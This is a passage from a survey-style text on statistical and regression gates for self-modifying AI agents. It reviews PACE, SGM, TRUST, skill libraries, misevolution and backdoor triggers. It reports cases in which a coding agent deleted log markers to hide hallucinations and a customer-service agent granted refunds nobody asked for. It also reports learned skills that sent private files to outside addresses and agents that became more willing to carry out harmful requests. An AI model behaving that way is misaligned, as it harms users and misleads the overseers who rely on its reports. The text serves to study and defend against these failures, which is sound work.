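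In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction that the agent could remove for a large gain. PACE accepted only that removal, while 30% to 42% of the greedy gate's acceptances were false. The results are encouraging, but the study was small, with five random seeds and a single author.

PACE can easily miss smaller gains, though. At its usual stake, the money grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements, so PACE will often reject a candidate that wins 60%, which is a real improvement, no matter how many tasks it runs. The 1 in 20 limit on false acceptances applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could produce five on average. The bets may also be unfair if the proposer has already learned from the same 40 tasks, a problem that ZayxShawn examines by experiment but not by proof.

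### Statistical Gödel Machines

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, since revised) limits the chance of even one false acceptance over the system's whole life. Its design, SGM, requires a justification for every change, as the original Gödel machine does, but accepts statistical evidence instead of a proof. It also compares only the average scores of two versions, while the original compares two whole futures.

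Let U be a version's expected score on a task drawn from a declared distribution, and let μ_k be the candidate's U minus the incumbent's at attempt k. The *null hypothesis*, the claim that the evidence has to overturn, is that μ_k ≤ 0. A change that makes no difference therefore counts as a false acceptance. Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The proposer suggests changes and may screen them on development tasks.
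2. The gate freezes the chosen candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It sets aside an error allowance, α_k, before seeing any results.
4. It runs both versions on freshly drawn tasks and records the difference in score on each one.
5. It accepts the candidate only if the test passes at level α_k. The allowance is gone either way.

If the gate draws its tasks only after the candidate is fixed, nobody can fit the candidate to those tasks. Testing the system with and without the candidate on the same tasks also helps, since a hard task lowers both scores without changing the difference between them.

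The allowances have to add up to no more than the total error budget, δ. One choice is

α_k = δ ÷ [k(k + 1)]

If attempt k gets δ/[k(k + 1)], the sum never exceeds δ, however many attempts there are, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and neighbouring terms cancel. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045.

The proof of the guarantee is short:

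1. If the candidate at attempt k is no better than the incumbent, the test accepts it with probability at most α_k, whatever happened before.
2. So the probability that attempt k ends in a false acceptance is at most α_k.
3. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. This is the *union bound*.
4. The sum of the α_k is at most δ, so the probability of any false acceptance, ever, is at most δ.

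The attempts don't have to be independent, which is essential because each accepted change affects what the proposer tries next. If nobody changes the score or the tasks, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change was a real improvement. The gate must count failed attempts too, and restarting the program must not reset k. A protected evaluator must keep this count, because otherwise a candidate could give itself a new budget.

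Wu and colleagues compared SGM with screening alone on a numerical problem for which they knew every true score. The system estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals, and each proposed change raised or lowered the number of intervals. The score was the share of curves for which the error stayed within a tolerance. Screening used eight pairs of results and accepted any change that did better. The researchers simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds at each tolerance.

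| Tolerance | Gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001 | Every test at 0.05 | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001 | SGM | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001 | Screening only | 0% | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001 | Every test at 0.05 | 0% | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001 | SGM | 0% | 61.0% | 1,021 |

At the looser tolerance, screening alone made a harmful mistake in about three runs out of four, but SGM ended less than two points higher and needed almost nine times as many evaluations. At the stricter tolerance, SGM used three times as many evaluations and gained nothing. Testing every candidate at 0.05, without a lifetime budget, did just as well as SGM at both tolerances. The experiment is therefore good evidence that it helps to confirm a promising result on fresh data, but hardly any evidence that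 the shrinking allowances help.

A second simulation made their drawback clearer. The gate with a lifetime budget made a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, against 3.35% to 3.95% for tests at a constant 0.05. Nearly all the extra false acceptances were changes that had no effect. When the larger available improvements were worth 0.10, SGM accepted about 0.3 useful changes per run and the simpler gate accepted about 1.3. About one fewer useful change per run seems a lot to give up to keep out mostly harmless changes, although useless rules and tools can still clutter an agent and slow it down.

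### How much evidence a small gain needs

For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired runs that is enough for one standard test, based on Hoeffding's inequality, to accept a true gain of μ with probability 1 − β:

n > (2 ÷ μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

With a true gain of 0.02, a lifetime budget of δ = 0.05 and an 80% chance of acceptance (β = 0.2), the first attempt needs about 51,000 paired runs. At that attempt α is 0.025, so √ln(1/α) is about 1.92 and √ln(1/β) is about 1.27. The square of their sum is about 10.2, and multiplying it by 2 ÷ 0.02² = 5,000 gives the number of runs. At the tenth attempt, √ln(1/α) rises to 2.77 and the number of runs needed rises to about 82,000.

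| True gain | First attempt | Tenth attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 3,300 |
| 0.05 | 8,100 | 13,100 |
| 0.02 | 51,000 | 82,000 |

The required sample size depends far more on the size of the gain than on the number of attempts. Halving the gain quadruples the sample size, whereas going from the first attempt to the tenth adds about 60%.

These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible scores. Suppose each task either succeeds or fails, and the two versions disagree on only 10% of tasks, with the candidate winning 6% and losing 4%. A test that counts wins and losses would then need roughly 2,000 paired runs at the first attempt and 4,300 at the tenth. That is practical for short tasks, but it is a lot for a coding agent that spends an hour on each one.

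Wu and colleagues used a counting test of this kind to train an image classifier. In each of two attempts, they drew 25,000 images at random from a fixed pool.

- **First attempt:** The candidate alone was right on 3,941 images and the incumbent alone on 954, so the gate accepted it. On separate images, accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 77.4%.
- **Second attempt:** The new candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development images, which would have satisfied a greedy gate. But it won only 401 disagreements and lost 405, so the gate rejected it.

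The revised paper also does not count several older results as certified improvements. One set of 30 paired training runs showed an average gain of 2.2 percentage points, but the matching lower bound on the gain was −66 points. With so few runs, this kind of bound is almost useless for judging whether a change helped.

A statistical test may eventually stop accepting changes, even if the system keeps proposing improvements. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of acceptances over an endless run is finite if the error allowances for the attempts have a finite sum and the strength of evidence from each attempt is limited. Gathering more evidence at later attempts can avoid this.

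Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, find a different ceiling on how far an agent can improve. Their gate requires enough improvement on failed tasks to outweigh measurement error plus the largest change it permits on tasks that used to succeed. Suppose the score counts successes, the gate permits an average change of 0.02 on the successful tasks, and the measurement errors come to 0.03. Once the agent fails on fewer than about 5% of tasks, even fixing every failure wouldn't raise the score enough for the gate to approve the change. Measuring each candidate's actual losses raises the ceiling, but the smaller gains then take more testing to confirm.

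There is little evidence yet about such gates in large agents. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines anytime-valid tests and an error budget with several other mechanisms in a coding agent. With all of them in place, the agent solved 34 of 52 software problems instead of 29 with one model, and 28 instead of 24 with another. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the gain, and the other mechanisms may explain the rest.

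### Limiting the share of bad changes

Forbidding even one false acceptance makes sense if a single bad change could do lasting damage. It is a harsh standard for an agent that tries hundreds of small edits and can undo most of them. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, limit the proportion of bad changes instead. Their gate, TRUST, controls the *false evolution rate*:

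FER = E[F ÷ max(R, 1)]

Here R is the number of changes the gate accepts, F is how many of those lower the true score by at least a tolerance ε, and E is the average over possible runs. TRUST keeps this rate below a chosen limit *q*.

The null hypothesis is now that the candidate loses ε or more. TRUST bets against it much as PACE does. The bettor's money is an *e-value*, a quantity that can't be negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. TRUST accepts a candidate when its e-value reaches 1/α.

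The allowance α grows with the number of changes already accepted, because one more mistake makes up a smaller share of a longer list. The main experiments used *q* = 0.30 and 30 rounds. If TRUST divided the budget equally among the rounds, α would be 0.01 × (changes accepted so far + 1), up to a cap. The first candidate would need an e-value of 100, but after four acceptances the requirement would fall to 20. SGM's requirement instead rises from 40 at the first attempt to 2,200 at the tenth.

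TRUST also lets a language model assign more of the budget to candidates that look promising. The model must assign it before the results come in, so its mistakes may make the agent miss some useful changes but can't invalidate the guarantee.

Reused tasks need a correction because a proposer that has seen earlier results can make a candidate look better than it is. TRUST rescales each difference in score to run from 0 to 1, so the null hypothesis is that the average is at most (1 − ε)/2. It then raises this threshold by ζ × β, where ζ is the chance that the next task is one it has used before and β is an allowance for the bias. (This β is unrelated to the one in the sample-size formula.) Gao and colleagues set ε to 0.10 and β to 0.01, so the threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.46 when every remaining task is a repeat. With these values, the guarantee holds only if reuse never makes a bad candidate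 look more than 2 points better on the original score. They give no way to estimate β from data.

The experiments tested the gates on two sets of reading questions and one set of programming problems, using two language models and five random seeds for each combination. The agent could edit its reasoning, routing, memory and workflow. There were 200 validation tasks and 300 separate test tasks.

| Gate | Average final gain, in points | Accepted changes that did not improve the agent | Improving candidates accepted, by setting |
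|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.6% | 38% to 60% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 4% to 16% |
| SGM, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0% to 3% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.8% | 11% to 21% |

The share of inferior changes among those accepted fell from 45.59% with the greedy gate to 2.78% with TRUST. The final scores differed much less, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations. But TRUST's progress was steadier, as its largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 0.05 points, against 5.0 for the greedy gate. The 2.78% figure is based on very few mistakes. Judging by the means and standard errors, they occurred in only two of TRUST's 30 runs.

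These results are much better than the guarantee, which covers only losses of 10 points or more and allows them to make up 30% of accepted changes on average. The 2.78% counts every accepted change that failed to help. The theorem doesn't explain this low rate, but one likely reason is that 200 tasks rarely provided enough evidence for a candidate to pass unless it was clearly good. With many more tasks, TRUST might accept more changes that lose a point or two, since it only has to rule out losses of 10 points or more.

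A limit on the proportion of bad changes also ignores how bad each one is. If an agent accepts 50 changes and five are bad, the proportion is 10% whether the five waste a little time or delete customers' data. It would be sensible for a system to use the strict limit for changes to permissions or safeguards and the looser one for edits that are easy to reverse.

### How tolerated losses add up

TRUST's tolerance lets small losses add up, as they could with the gate that allowed each candidate to score 0.03 below its predecessor. If ten accepted changes each lost 5 points, the false evolution rate would still be zero, because no single loss would reach 10 points.

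A drug trial may have to show only that a new drug is not much worse than the current one. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, the small losses can build up, a problem drug regulators call *bio-creep*.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same danger in medical software that learns from new data. Under its definition, an update is acceptable if no measure of accuracy falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. The paper compares two simple policies, one that tests each update against the version currently in use and another that always tests against the original.

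One of their examples is ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It detected 87% of blockages and correctly cleared 89% of scans without one. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and each update lowers the detection rate by 1.5 points but raises the rate of correctly cleared scans by 0.1 points. The first policy could approve ten of these updates in a row, leaving software that detects only 72% of blockages and correctly clears 90% of scans without one. The second policy would reject the second update, because it would lower detection to 84%, more than 2 points below the original 87%. But if good updates had raised detection to 95%, the second policy could still approve one that lowered it to 86%.

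A gate can close both gaps by requiring each candidate to stay within the margin of the best version so far. Small losses then can't add up to more than one margin, apart from measurement error. Feng and colleagues also design two policies that limit the number or proportion of bad approvals over time. In their simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under policies without such limits. The new policies controlled it and still approved most of the useful updates they could detect.

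A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), points out that these procedures control the error rate only if the data distribution stays the same. But hospitals get new scanners and new kinds of patients, and a coding agent's users start asking for different things.

### A claimed limit on safety classifiers

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, a single-author preprint from March 2026, Scrivens argues that better statistics cannot fix one large family of gates. These gates examine some features of a proposed change to a system's parameters and classify the change as safe or unsafe. Scrivens asks whether such a gate can keep the total risk finite over an endless series of changes while still accepting an unlimited number of safe ones.

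Let δ be the share of unsafe changes that the gate accepts at some step, and T the share of safe changes it accepts. The main inequality is

T ≤ C × δ^β

where C depends on how different the safe and unsafe changes look, and β is another constant, between 0 and 1. The argument runs like this:

1. Assume that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any set of features found among safe changes can also occur among unsafe ones.
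2. T is then the total, over everything the gate accepts, of how common each set of features is among unsafe changes times how much more common it is among safe ones.
3. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, splits this total into two factors. One measures the difference between safe and unsafe changes and gives C. The other is δ^β.
4. To keep the total risk finite, δ has to shrink. If it shrinks like 1/n², for example, a suitable choice of β makes the upper limits on T add up to a finite number as well.

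Scrivens acknowledges that this last step does not hold for some schedules on which the risk shrinks very slowly, so the preprint also derives a limit for a fixed number of changes. Suppose the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart. A gate has to judge a million changes with a total risk budget of 1, so δ is one in a million. The best possible classifier then accepts only about 87 in a million safe changes. The preprint compares this with 500,000 for a verifier.

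The verifier starts from a version already shown to be safe by a margin *m*, such as a robot that always stays at least 10 centimetres from any obstacle. If changing the parameters by one unit shifts the robot's path by at most *L* centimetres, any version within a distance *m*/*L* of the original is also safe. The verifier only has to measure that distance, and it accepts no unsafe change as long as *m* and *L* are correct.

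The inequality is standard, as Scrivens says. The conclusion that safety gates should use verification rather than classification is much harder to accept, because the two gates have different information. The classifier uses a few features in which safe and unsafe changes are assumed to overlap, while the verifier uses all the parameters and L. The verifier is also a kind of classifier, since it measures a distance and returns yes or no. If the classifier's features included the distance from the verified version, the overlap would disappear inside the safe region and the limit would no longer apply there.

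The figure of 87 also depends on the gate never gathering more evidence about a candidate. If the gate could average 25 independent readings of each change, the centres of the two bell curves would be five standard deviations apart instead of one. It could then accept about 600,000 safe changes in a million within the same risk budget. SGM's sample sizes are reassuring for the same reason. Even at the millionth attempt, the test for a gain of 0.02 would need about 231,000 paired runs, only four and a half times as many as the first. If a dangerous change behaves exactly like a safe one in every test, though, extra runs don't help, and the preprint's pessimistic conclusion seems justified.

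There is as much reason to doubt the verifier's 500,000 as the classifier's 87. The figure is based on the assumption that half of all safe changes fall inside the safe region, which depends on the changes being small. It also counts safe changes whether or not they improve the system. A system that keeps improving will eventually reach the edge of the region, and someone will then have to verify a new starting point.

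Scrivens tested the idea on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. All 50 sampled changes inside the region kept the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, below twice its starting value, which was the only criterion for safety. The value of L was estimated from random probes, with a safety factor of five, and was not a proven bound. For a model with about 7 billion parameters, the formula that does give a proven bound allowed only two training steps. The preprint excludes changes drawn from a discrete set, so it may not apply to edits of an agent's instructions or code.

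### What a passed test certifies

Even with better mathematics, all the tests that compare scores can show only that a change improves an average, for a score and a distribution of tasks that someone chose in advance.

If enough of the test tasks were database queries, the query module from the first section would pass a sound test, and the certificate would be correct. The module would still slightly harm an agent whose owners care equally about all three kinds of work.

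Averages also hide rare disasters. A change that wipes a user's files once in 10,000 tasks lowers the success rate by only 0.0001, so a tiny gain on ordinary tasks can outweigh it. Wu and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't limit such catastrophic losses. The system's owner can penalize these failures much more heavily in the score, but someone has to anticipate them, and the test has to run long enough for one to occur.

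The recorded score may be wrong. The coding agent that deleted the markers from its logs would probably have passed any of these tests, because the deletion hides hallucinations on new tasks as well as old ones, and more runs would have made the evidence for the change look stronger.

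## Re-running earlier tasks to find damage elsewhere

A change can raise an agent's average score and still make it fail tasks it used to complete. Programmers look for this kind of damage with *regression tests*. They keep cases that a program once handled correctly and run them again after every change. An agent that edits its own instructions can use the same method to decide whether to keep an edit.

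In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Sina Tayebati and colleagues describe such a gate and its results on more than 2,000 plain-text rules that agents wrote for themselves. The model's weights stay fixed.

### Replaying old sessions

The system works like this:

1. After each turn, an evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if the agent has gone ten turns without progress and its best score is still below 0.5, or if the score falls more than 0.15 below its peak.
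2. If a closer look at the latest turn also finds a failure, such as a wrong tool call, the system saves the session so that it can replay it later.
3. The agent reads a notice about the problem and writes a rule meant to prevent it.
4. The gate replays up to three failed sessions and up to two *protected cases* with the new rule in force.

A protected case is a saved session together with the measures on which it scored well. The session may have failed in other ways. For example, if an agent used its tools correctly but never finished the task, the gate protects the tool scores.

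Let Δⱼ(s) be the replay's score on measure j in session s, minus the score that the system recorded when it saved the session. Let t be the measure that the rule should improve. The gate keeps the rule if both of these conditions hold:

Δₜ(s) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed session s

Δⱼ(s) > −0.05 for every replayed session s and every measure j

Suppose an agent deleted the wrong file and then wrote itself a rule to verify the path before any destructive action. In a replay of the failed session, the rule raises task completion by 0.30. In a protected case, the agent spends so many turns verifying paths that task completion falls by 0.08. The gate rejects the rule because no improvement can make up for a drop of 0.05 or more.

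The agent can't edit the evaluator, the gate, the saved sessions or the record of accepted rules. The design assumes the agent won't look for a way around them.

Some sessions are impractical to replay because someone would have to rebuild the whole environment. For these, the gate checks the next three sessions and accepts the rule if the failure stops or becomes at least 5 percentage points less frequent. This test has no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. On one benchmark where the gate could use only this test, it accepted all 70 rules that agents proposed.

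### Rules that fix one thing and break another

Tayebati and colleagues ran agents with and without the harness on three families of benchmarks: AppWorld (168 tasks that involve using apps), Terminal-Bench (10 command-line tasks) and τ²-bench (50 customer service tasks for an airline and 114 for a shop). They used four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, for a total of 16 matched pairs of runs. Each agent tried every task four times.

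The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 1,244. Replay decided about a third of the cases:

| Result of the replay | Rules |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 420 |
| Rejected: fixed its own failure but damaged something that had worked | 211 |
| Rejected: did not fix its own failure | 172 |

Of the 383 rejected rules, 211 (55%) were collateral regressions. A gate that checked only whether a rule fixed its target failure would have accepted all 211. In one case, task completion in a protected session fell by 0.60.

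The true number of harmful rules could be higher. The gate checked each rule against at most two protected cases, which weren't chosen for their relevance to the rule, so some of the 1,244 accepted rules probably did damage it didn't detect.

But the figure of 211 could also be too high. The gate selects old sessions by their scores, then compares each replay with that same score. Sessions that scored unusually badly tend to do better the second time, and those that scored unusually well tend to do worse. A rule that did nothing could therefore appear to fix a failure and damage a protected case. With five sessions and four measures, the gate also compares 20 scores. If each had an independent 3% chance of dropping by 0.05 through luck, the gate would reject 46% of harmless rules. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeated replays agree.

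Replaying each session several times, both with and without the rule, would largely solve this problem. Until someone does that, the result is good evidence that a gate should check more than the failure a rule was meant to fix, but it doesn't reliably show how often such rules do harm.

The harness had a modest effect on the agents' work. The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in only two. Terra's score on AppWorld rose from 0.701 to 0.723 (interval 0.006 to 0.040), and Sonnet 5's score on the shop tasks rose from 0.669 to 0.701 (0.003 to 0.061). Gains in all 16 pairs would be surprising if the harness did nothing, although the pairs share tasks and each used only one random seed.

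It is harder to say whether the *gate* helped. The harness also alerts the agent when it is stuck, which might help even if every rule were worthless. Tayebati and colleagues designed, but did not run, an experiment that would settle this by testing an agent with the same harness that adopts its rules immediately. They point out that this agent wouldn't propose the same 211 rules, because each bad rule it kept would change its later failures and the rules it wrote in response. The experiment would therefore have to compare whole runs. The harness also costs 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and takes roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

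### When accepted rules add up to a worse agent

On AppWorld, Luna's lead over the plain agent fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to 0.009 in the second and 0.006 in the third, and in the last quarter Luna was behind by 0.016. Over the same period, its average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and all of those rules had passed the gate.

This is only one run. The paper reports progress over time for five runs, of which three improved and two declined. Terra went from 10 rules to 47 on the same tasks and stayed ahead throughout. Luna's decline has a p-value of 0.022, but even if rules had no cumulative effect, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing a result that strong in at least one of five runs.

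If the decline is real, it has two likely causes. One is *context dilution*, in which the model attends less to each rule as the number of rules grows. Luna's input per turn grew from 1.5 to 2.5 times the plain agent's. The other is *rule interference*, in which rules that are sensible separately conflict with each other. For example, one rule might require the agent to confirm every purchase, and another to avoid unnecessary questions. The data are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

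The harness also had a check on the whole rule set, which replayed the saved sessions under all the active rules. It could easily have missed this decline, for three reasons:

- It replayed only sessions in which something had once failed, while the decline showed up across the full stream of tasks.
- It looked for drops of at least 0.05 in a single session, and the losses were smaller and more spread out.
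- A replay may not reproduce what the agent had retrieved from its rule files during live work. If the trouble came from searching a crowded collection, it might disappear in the replay.

Other experiments show that dilution can be severe. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports a test in which an agent picked the right skill 96% to 98% of the time from a library of 16 to 32 skills. Accuracy fell to 78% with 128 skills and 64% with 256. In *EconSkills* (2026), web agents completed 28.1% of tasks without any skills and 11.4% with all 50 skills in their context. When the system retrieved five skills for each task, they completed 28.3%, about the same as with none.

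There doesn't seem to be one size at which a skill library becomes too large. *Skill-Use* (2026) found that most of the damage occurred when the library grew from one skill to ten, mainly because agents stopped using any skill at all. In *SkillCoach* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash began to choose worse after about 26 irrelevant skills, while another model did so only after about 194. In *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026), by contrast, performance kept rising until the library had about 200 skills and then levelled off. In *SkillOps* (2026), the success rates of several methods hardly changed between 200 and 2,000 skills, though one method lost about 4 percentage points for each additional 1,000. So seventy rules are not obviously too many for an agent that can find the right one.

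Researchers could help separate the two explanations by replacing most of Luna's rules with irrelevant text of the same length. If the agent still did badly, dilution would be the better explanation, but if it recovered, the content of the rules would be the cause.

Small permitted losses can also add up, as in the medical software example. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the total loss on an old kind of task is limited only by the sum of the losses permitted at each change. Luna's AppWorld run accepted 78 rules, so even if each one had kept its loss below 0.05, the limit would be 3.9 on a scale that stops at 1. The check on the whole set avoids this problem for saved sessions because it compares each one with a fixed earlier score, but it doesn't cover tasks that nobody saved.

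### Catastrophic interference

Neural networks have a more severe version of this problem. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described *catastrophic interference*, in which a network that learns something new abruptly loses what it learned before, because it stores old and new knowledge in the same weights.

Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 0.5. It then trains only on a new case, where the input (1, 0) should give 0. Only w₁ affects that output, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5. The old case now gives 0.5 instead of 1. Weights of 0 and 1 would get both cases right, and the network would learn them if the old case stayed in the training data.

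Replaying old examples during training therefore remedies the damage that replaying them in a gate only detects. A developer who does both needs separate examples for each, because a network can do well on the examples replayed in training and still forget others.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar loss in models that trained themselves by setting and solving coding problems. Every model tested became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety kept drifting down over the 200 training steps that the researchers followed. A separate agent, which operates a computer, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before its self-training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

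Shao and colleagues describe the computer-using agent's loss of safe behavior as catastrophic forgetting. That may be right, but the training could also have taught these systems a general habit of completing any task they receive. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

Damage from a new text rule is easier to undo than damage from a change to a model's weights. The new rule may make an old one less effective, but the old one is still in the file, and someone can delete the new one. Developers can also restore an earlier copy of the weights, but they then lose everything the model has learned since.

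### Misevolution

Agents can become less cautious without any change to their weights. Shao and colleagues define *misevolution* as self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful results. They looked for it in memory, tools and workflows as well as in weights.

In one experiment, a coding agent spent three rounds on ordinary software problems and saved the strategies it learned. In another, a program called AFlow searched for the workflow that solved the most programming exercises. The researchers then asked each agent to write harmful code.

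| What changed | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmful requests completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | 99.4% → 54.4% | 0.6% → 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% → 5.6% | 54.4% → 83.1% |

The new workflow generated three answers and chose the best one. For harmful requests, this created a risk that was easy to miss, because the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous.

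An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from its memories about what people want. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved well for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun offering refunds that customers hadn't asked for. When the researchers wrote similar histories by hand for 40 test cases, leading models followed the misleading lesson more than 60% of the time, but never did so without the memories. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

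The results for tools are harder to interpret. Agents first did a harmless job for which it made sense to write a tool, such as unpacking an archive, and then a similar job in which the archive might contain a malicious file path. They acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second jobs on average. There is no matching figure for agents without a saved tool, so the result shows that agents write and use tools carelessly, but not that reuse makes them more careless. The same agents almost never rejected outside code with hidden malicious content. The best model refused 7.28% of such projects, and a direct instruction to check for safety raised that to 69%.

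Later work confirms the result for memory with better controls. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues gave seven models memories that came only from harmless tasks. All seven then carried out more harmful requests, and the problem grew as agents retrieved more memories at once. They also replaced the memories with neutral instructions of the same length. GPT-4o complied with 37% of harmful browser requests without memories, 51% with them and 38% with the neutral text, so length alone explains very little of the effect. The memories mostly showed agents completing tasks and hardly ever declining to act. Adding memories of refusals helped, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too.

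A saved skill can also cause harm during an innocent task. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Weeks later, someone asks for the standard setup, and the agent sends their files too.

To measure this, Mao and colleagues gave agents nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, then cleared everything except the skill library and gave them three more harmless tasks. They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, all using the same underlying model. Every combination wrote unsafe skills, 19 later loaded one, and 15 did harm in the final tasks. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the final tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

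This is compatible with the finding that harmless experience makes agents less safe, because Zhao and colleagues tested how agents respond to harmful requests, while the final tasks here were harmless. Harmless experience seems to make an agent more willing to obey a harmful request, and bad experience can make it do harm that nobody requested.

Learning skills also raised success on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, so a gate that measured only useful work would have passed many of them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that successful reuse of a memory or skill does not show whether it is safe unless someone also measures safety. The protected cases in a regression test should therefore include requests that the agent used to refuse, as well as tasks that it used to complete.

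### Adopting a change in stages

No collection of old tasks covers everything, so it makes sense to introduce an accepted change gradually. The first stage is an isolated trial on copies of files and accounts. Each task should have a new test environment, as in the skill experiments, so that any lasting effect must come from the component being tested. The self-healing harness provides weaker isolation because a new rule is already active while the gate is still collecting evidence. The rule can therefore do damage in a live session before the gate rejects it.

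Next, the agent can use the component on real work with limited permissions. A new database module might read records but not change them, and a new e-mail skill might write drafts for a person to send. These limits have to apply to the whole agent because, as Wei and colleagues note, a change to one module can cause failures elsewhere through its outputs or through shared data.

The owner can then widen the permissions while monitoring the results. Monitoring has to cover many tasks, because a component that does harm in 1% of tasks still has a 5% chance of completing 300 without an incident. The owner also needs a record of which components were active in each task to know what to remove.

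Removing tools has to be a normal part of the process, because a system that selects only for usefulness would keep a dangerous tool that proves useful. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the growth of an agent's tools is irreversible, since such a tool survives into every later generation. "Irreversible" is too strong, because an owner can delete the tool.

Mao and colleagues built a safeguard, SafeEvolve, that removes skills. It cuts unsafe steps out of new skills and counts the harmful outcomes that follow each skill. A second version, SafeEvolve-UP, also tests whether a repaired skill still works. It first makes a suspect skill less likely to be chosen, then puts it in a quarantine that can be lifted, and finally retires it. The comparison below covers 150 final tasks for each method.

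| Safeguard | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging usefulness only | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing rule-based tool | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3% | 52.0% |

Most of the reduction in harmful tasks came from ordinary housekeeping. Controls that did this housekeeping without considering safety cut the number of harmful tasks from 32 to 12 and made the agent more useful. The three methods aimed at safety had 6, 7 and 8 harmful tasks, which is too close to rank them, but the agent could complete considerably more of its work with SecureClaw than with SafeEvolve.

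### What rollback cannot undo

If a change turns out badly, the owner can go back to an earlier version, which is easiest soon after the change. Later, the agent may have written memories influenced by a bad rule or built new skills from a bad skill, and deleting the original rule or skill leaves these in place. A record of where each component came from makes it possible to find them.

Even a perfect restoration of the software leaves some harms as they were:

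- **Disclosed secrets.** If a skill has sent passwords to an outside address, deleting the skill doesn't bring them back. The owner has to change the passwords, and there is no equivalent remedy for medical records.
- **Actions in the world.** The agent may have sent messages, made payments, deleted files that had no backup or damaged equipment. Some of these are reversible, but only with someone else's cooperation.
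- **Copies elsewhere.** Other agents may have downloaded the skill, or developers may have trained a model on its results.
- **Harm before anyone noticed.** In two of the combinations that Mao and colleagues studied, agents did something harmful in 40.7% of the harmless tasks during learning when the malicious tasks came first, and in 19.8% when they came last. The final libraries were about equally dangerous. An unsafe skill that arrived earlier simply had more time to do damage.

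An owner can therefore let a new component work while the evidence comes in, if its mistakes are easy to reverse. Before each payment, deletion or action that sends private data outside, a person or a program that the agent can't edit has to give approval.

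## Hidden behaviour in acquired components

Approval before each risky action works well for payments and deletions, but less well when the new component is a downloaded model, because the model affects everything the agent writes and decides. The supplier may have planted a *backdoor*, harmful behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular *trigger*. Training may also have given the model unwanted behaviour that even the supplier doesn't know about.

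### What testing can show about untried inputs

A component can pass thousands of ordinary tasks and still misbehave on an input that rarely occurs by chance. Someone who knows this trigger can supply it deliberately. If the trigger is a specific string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so a tester who tries a million of them has about a 1 in 209,000 chance of finding it.

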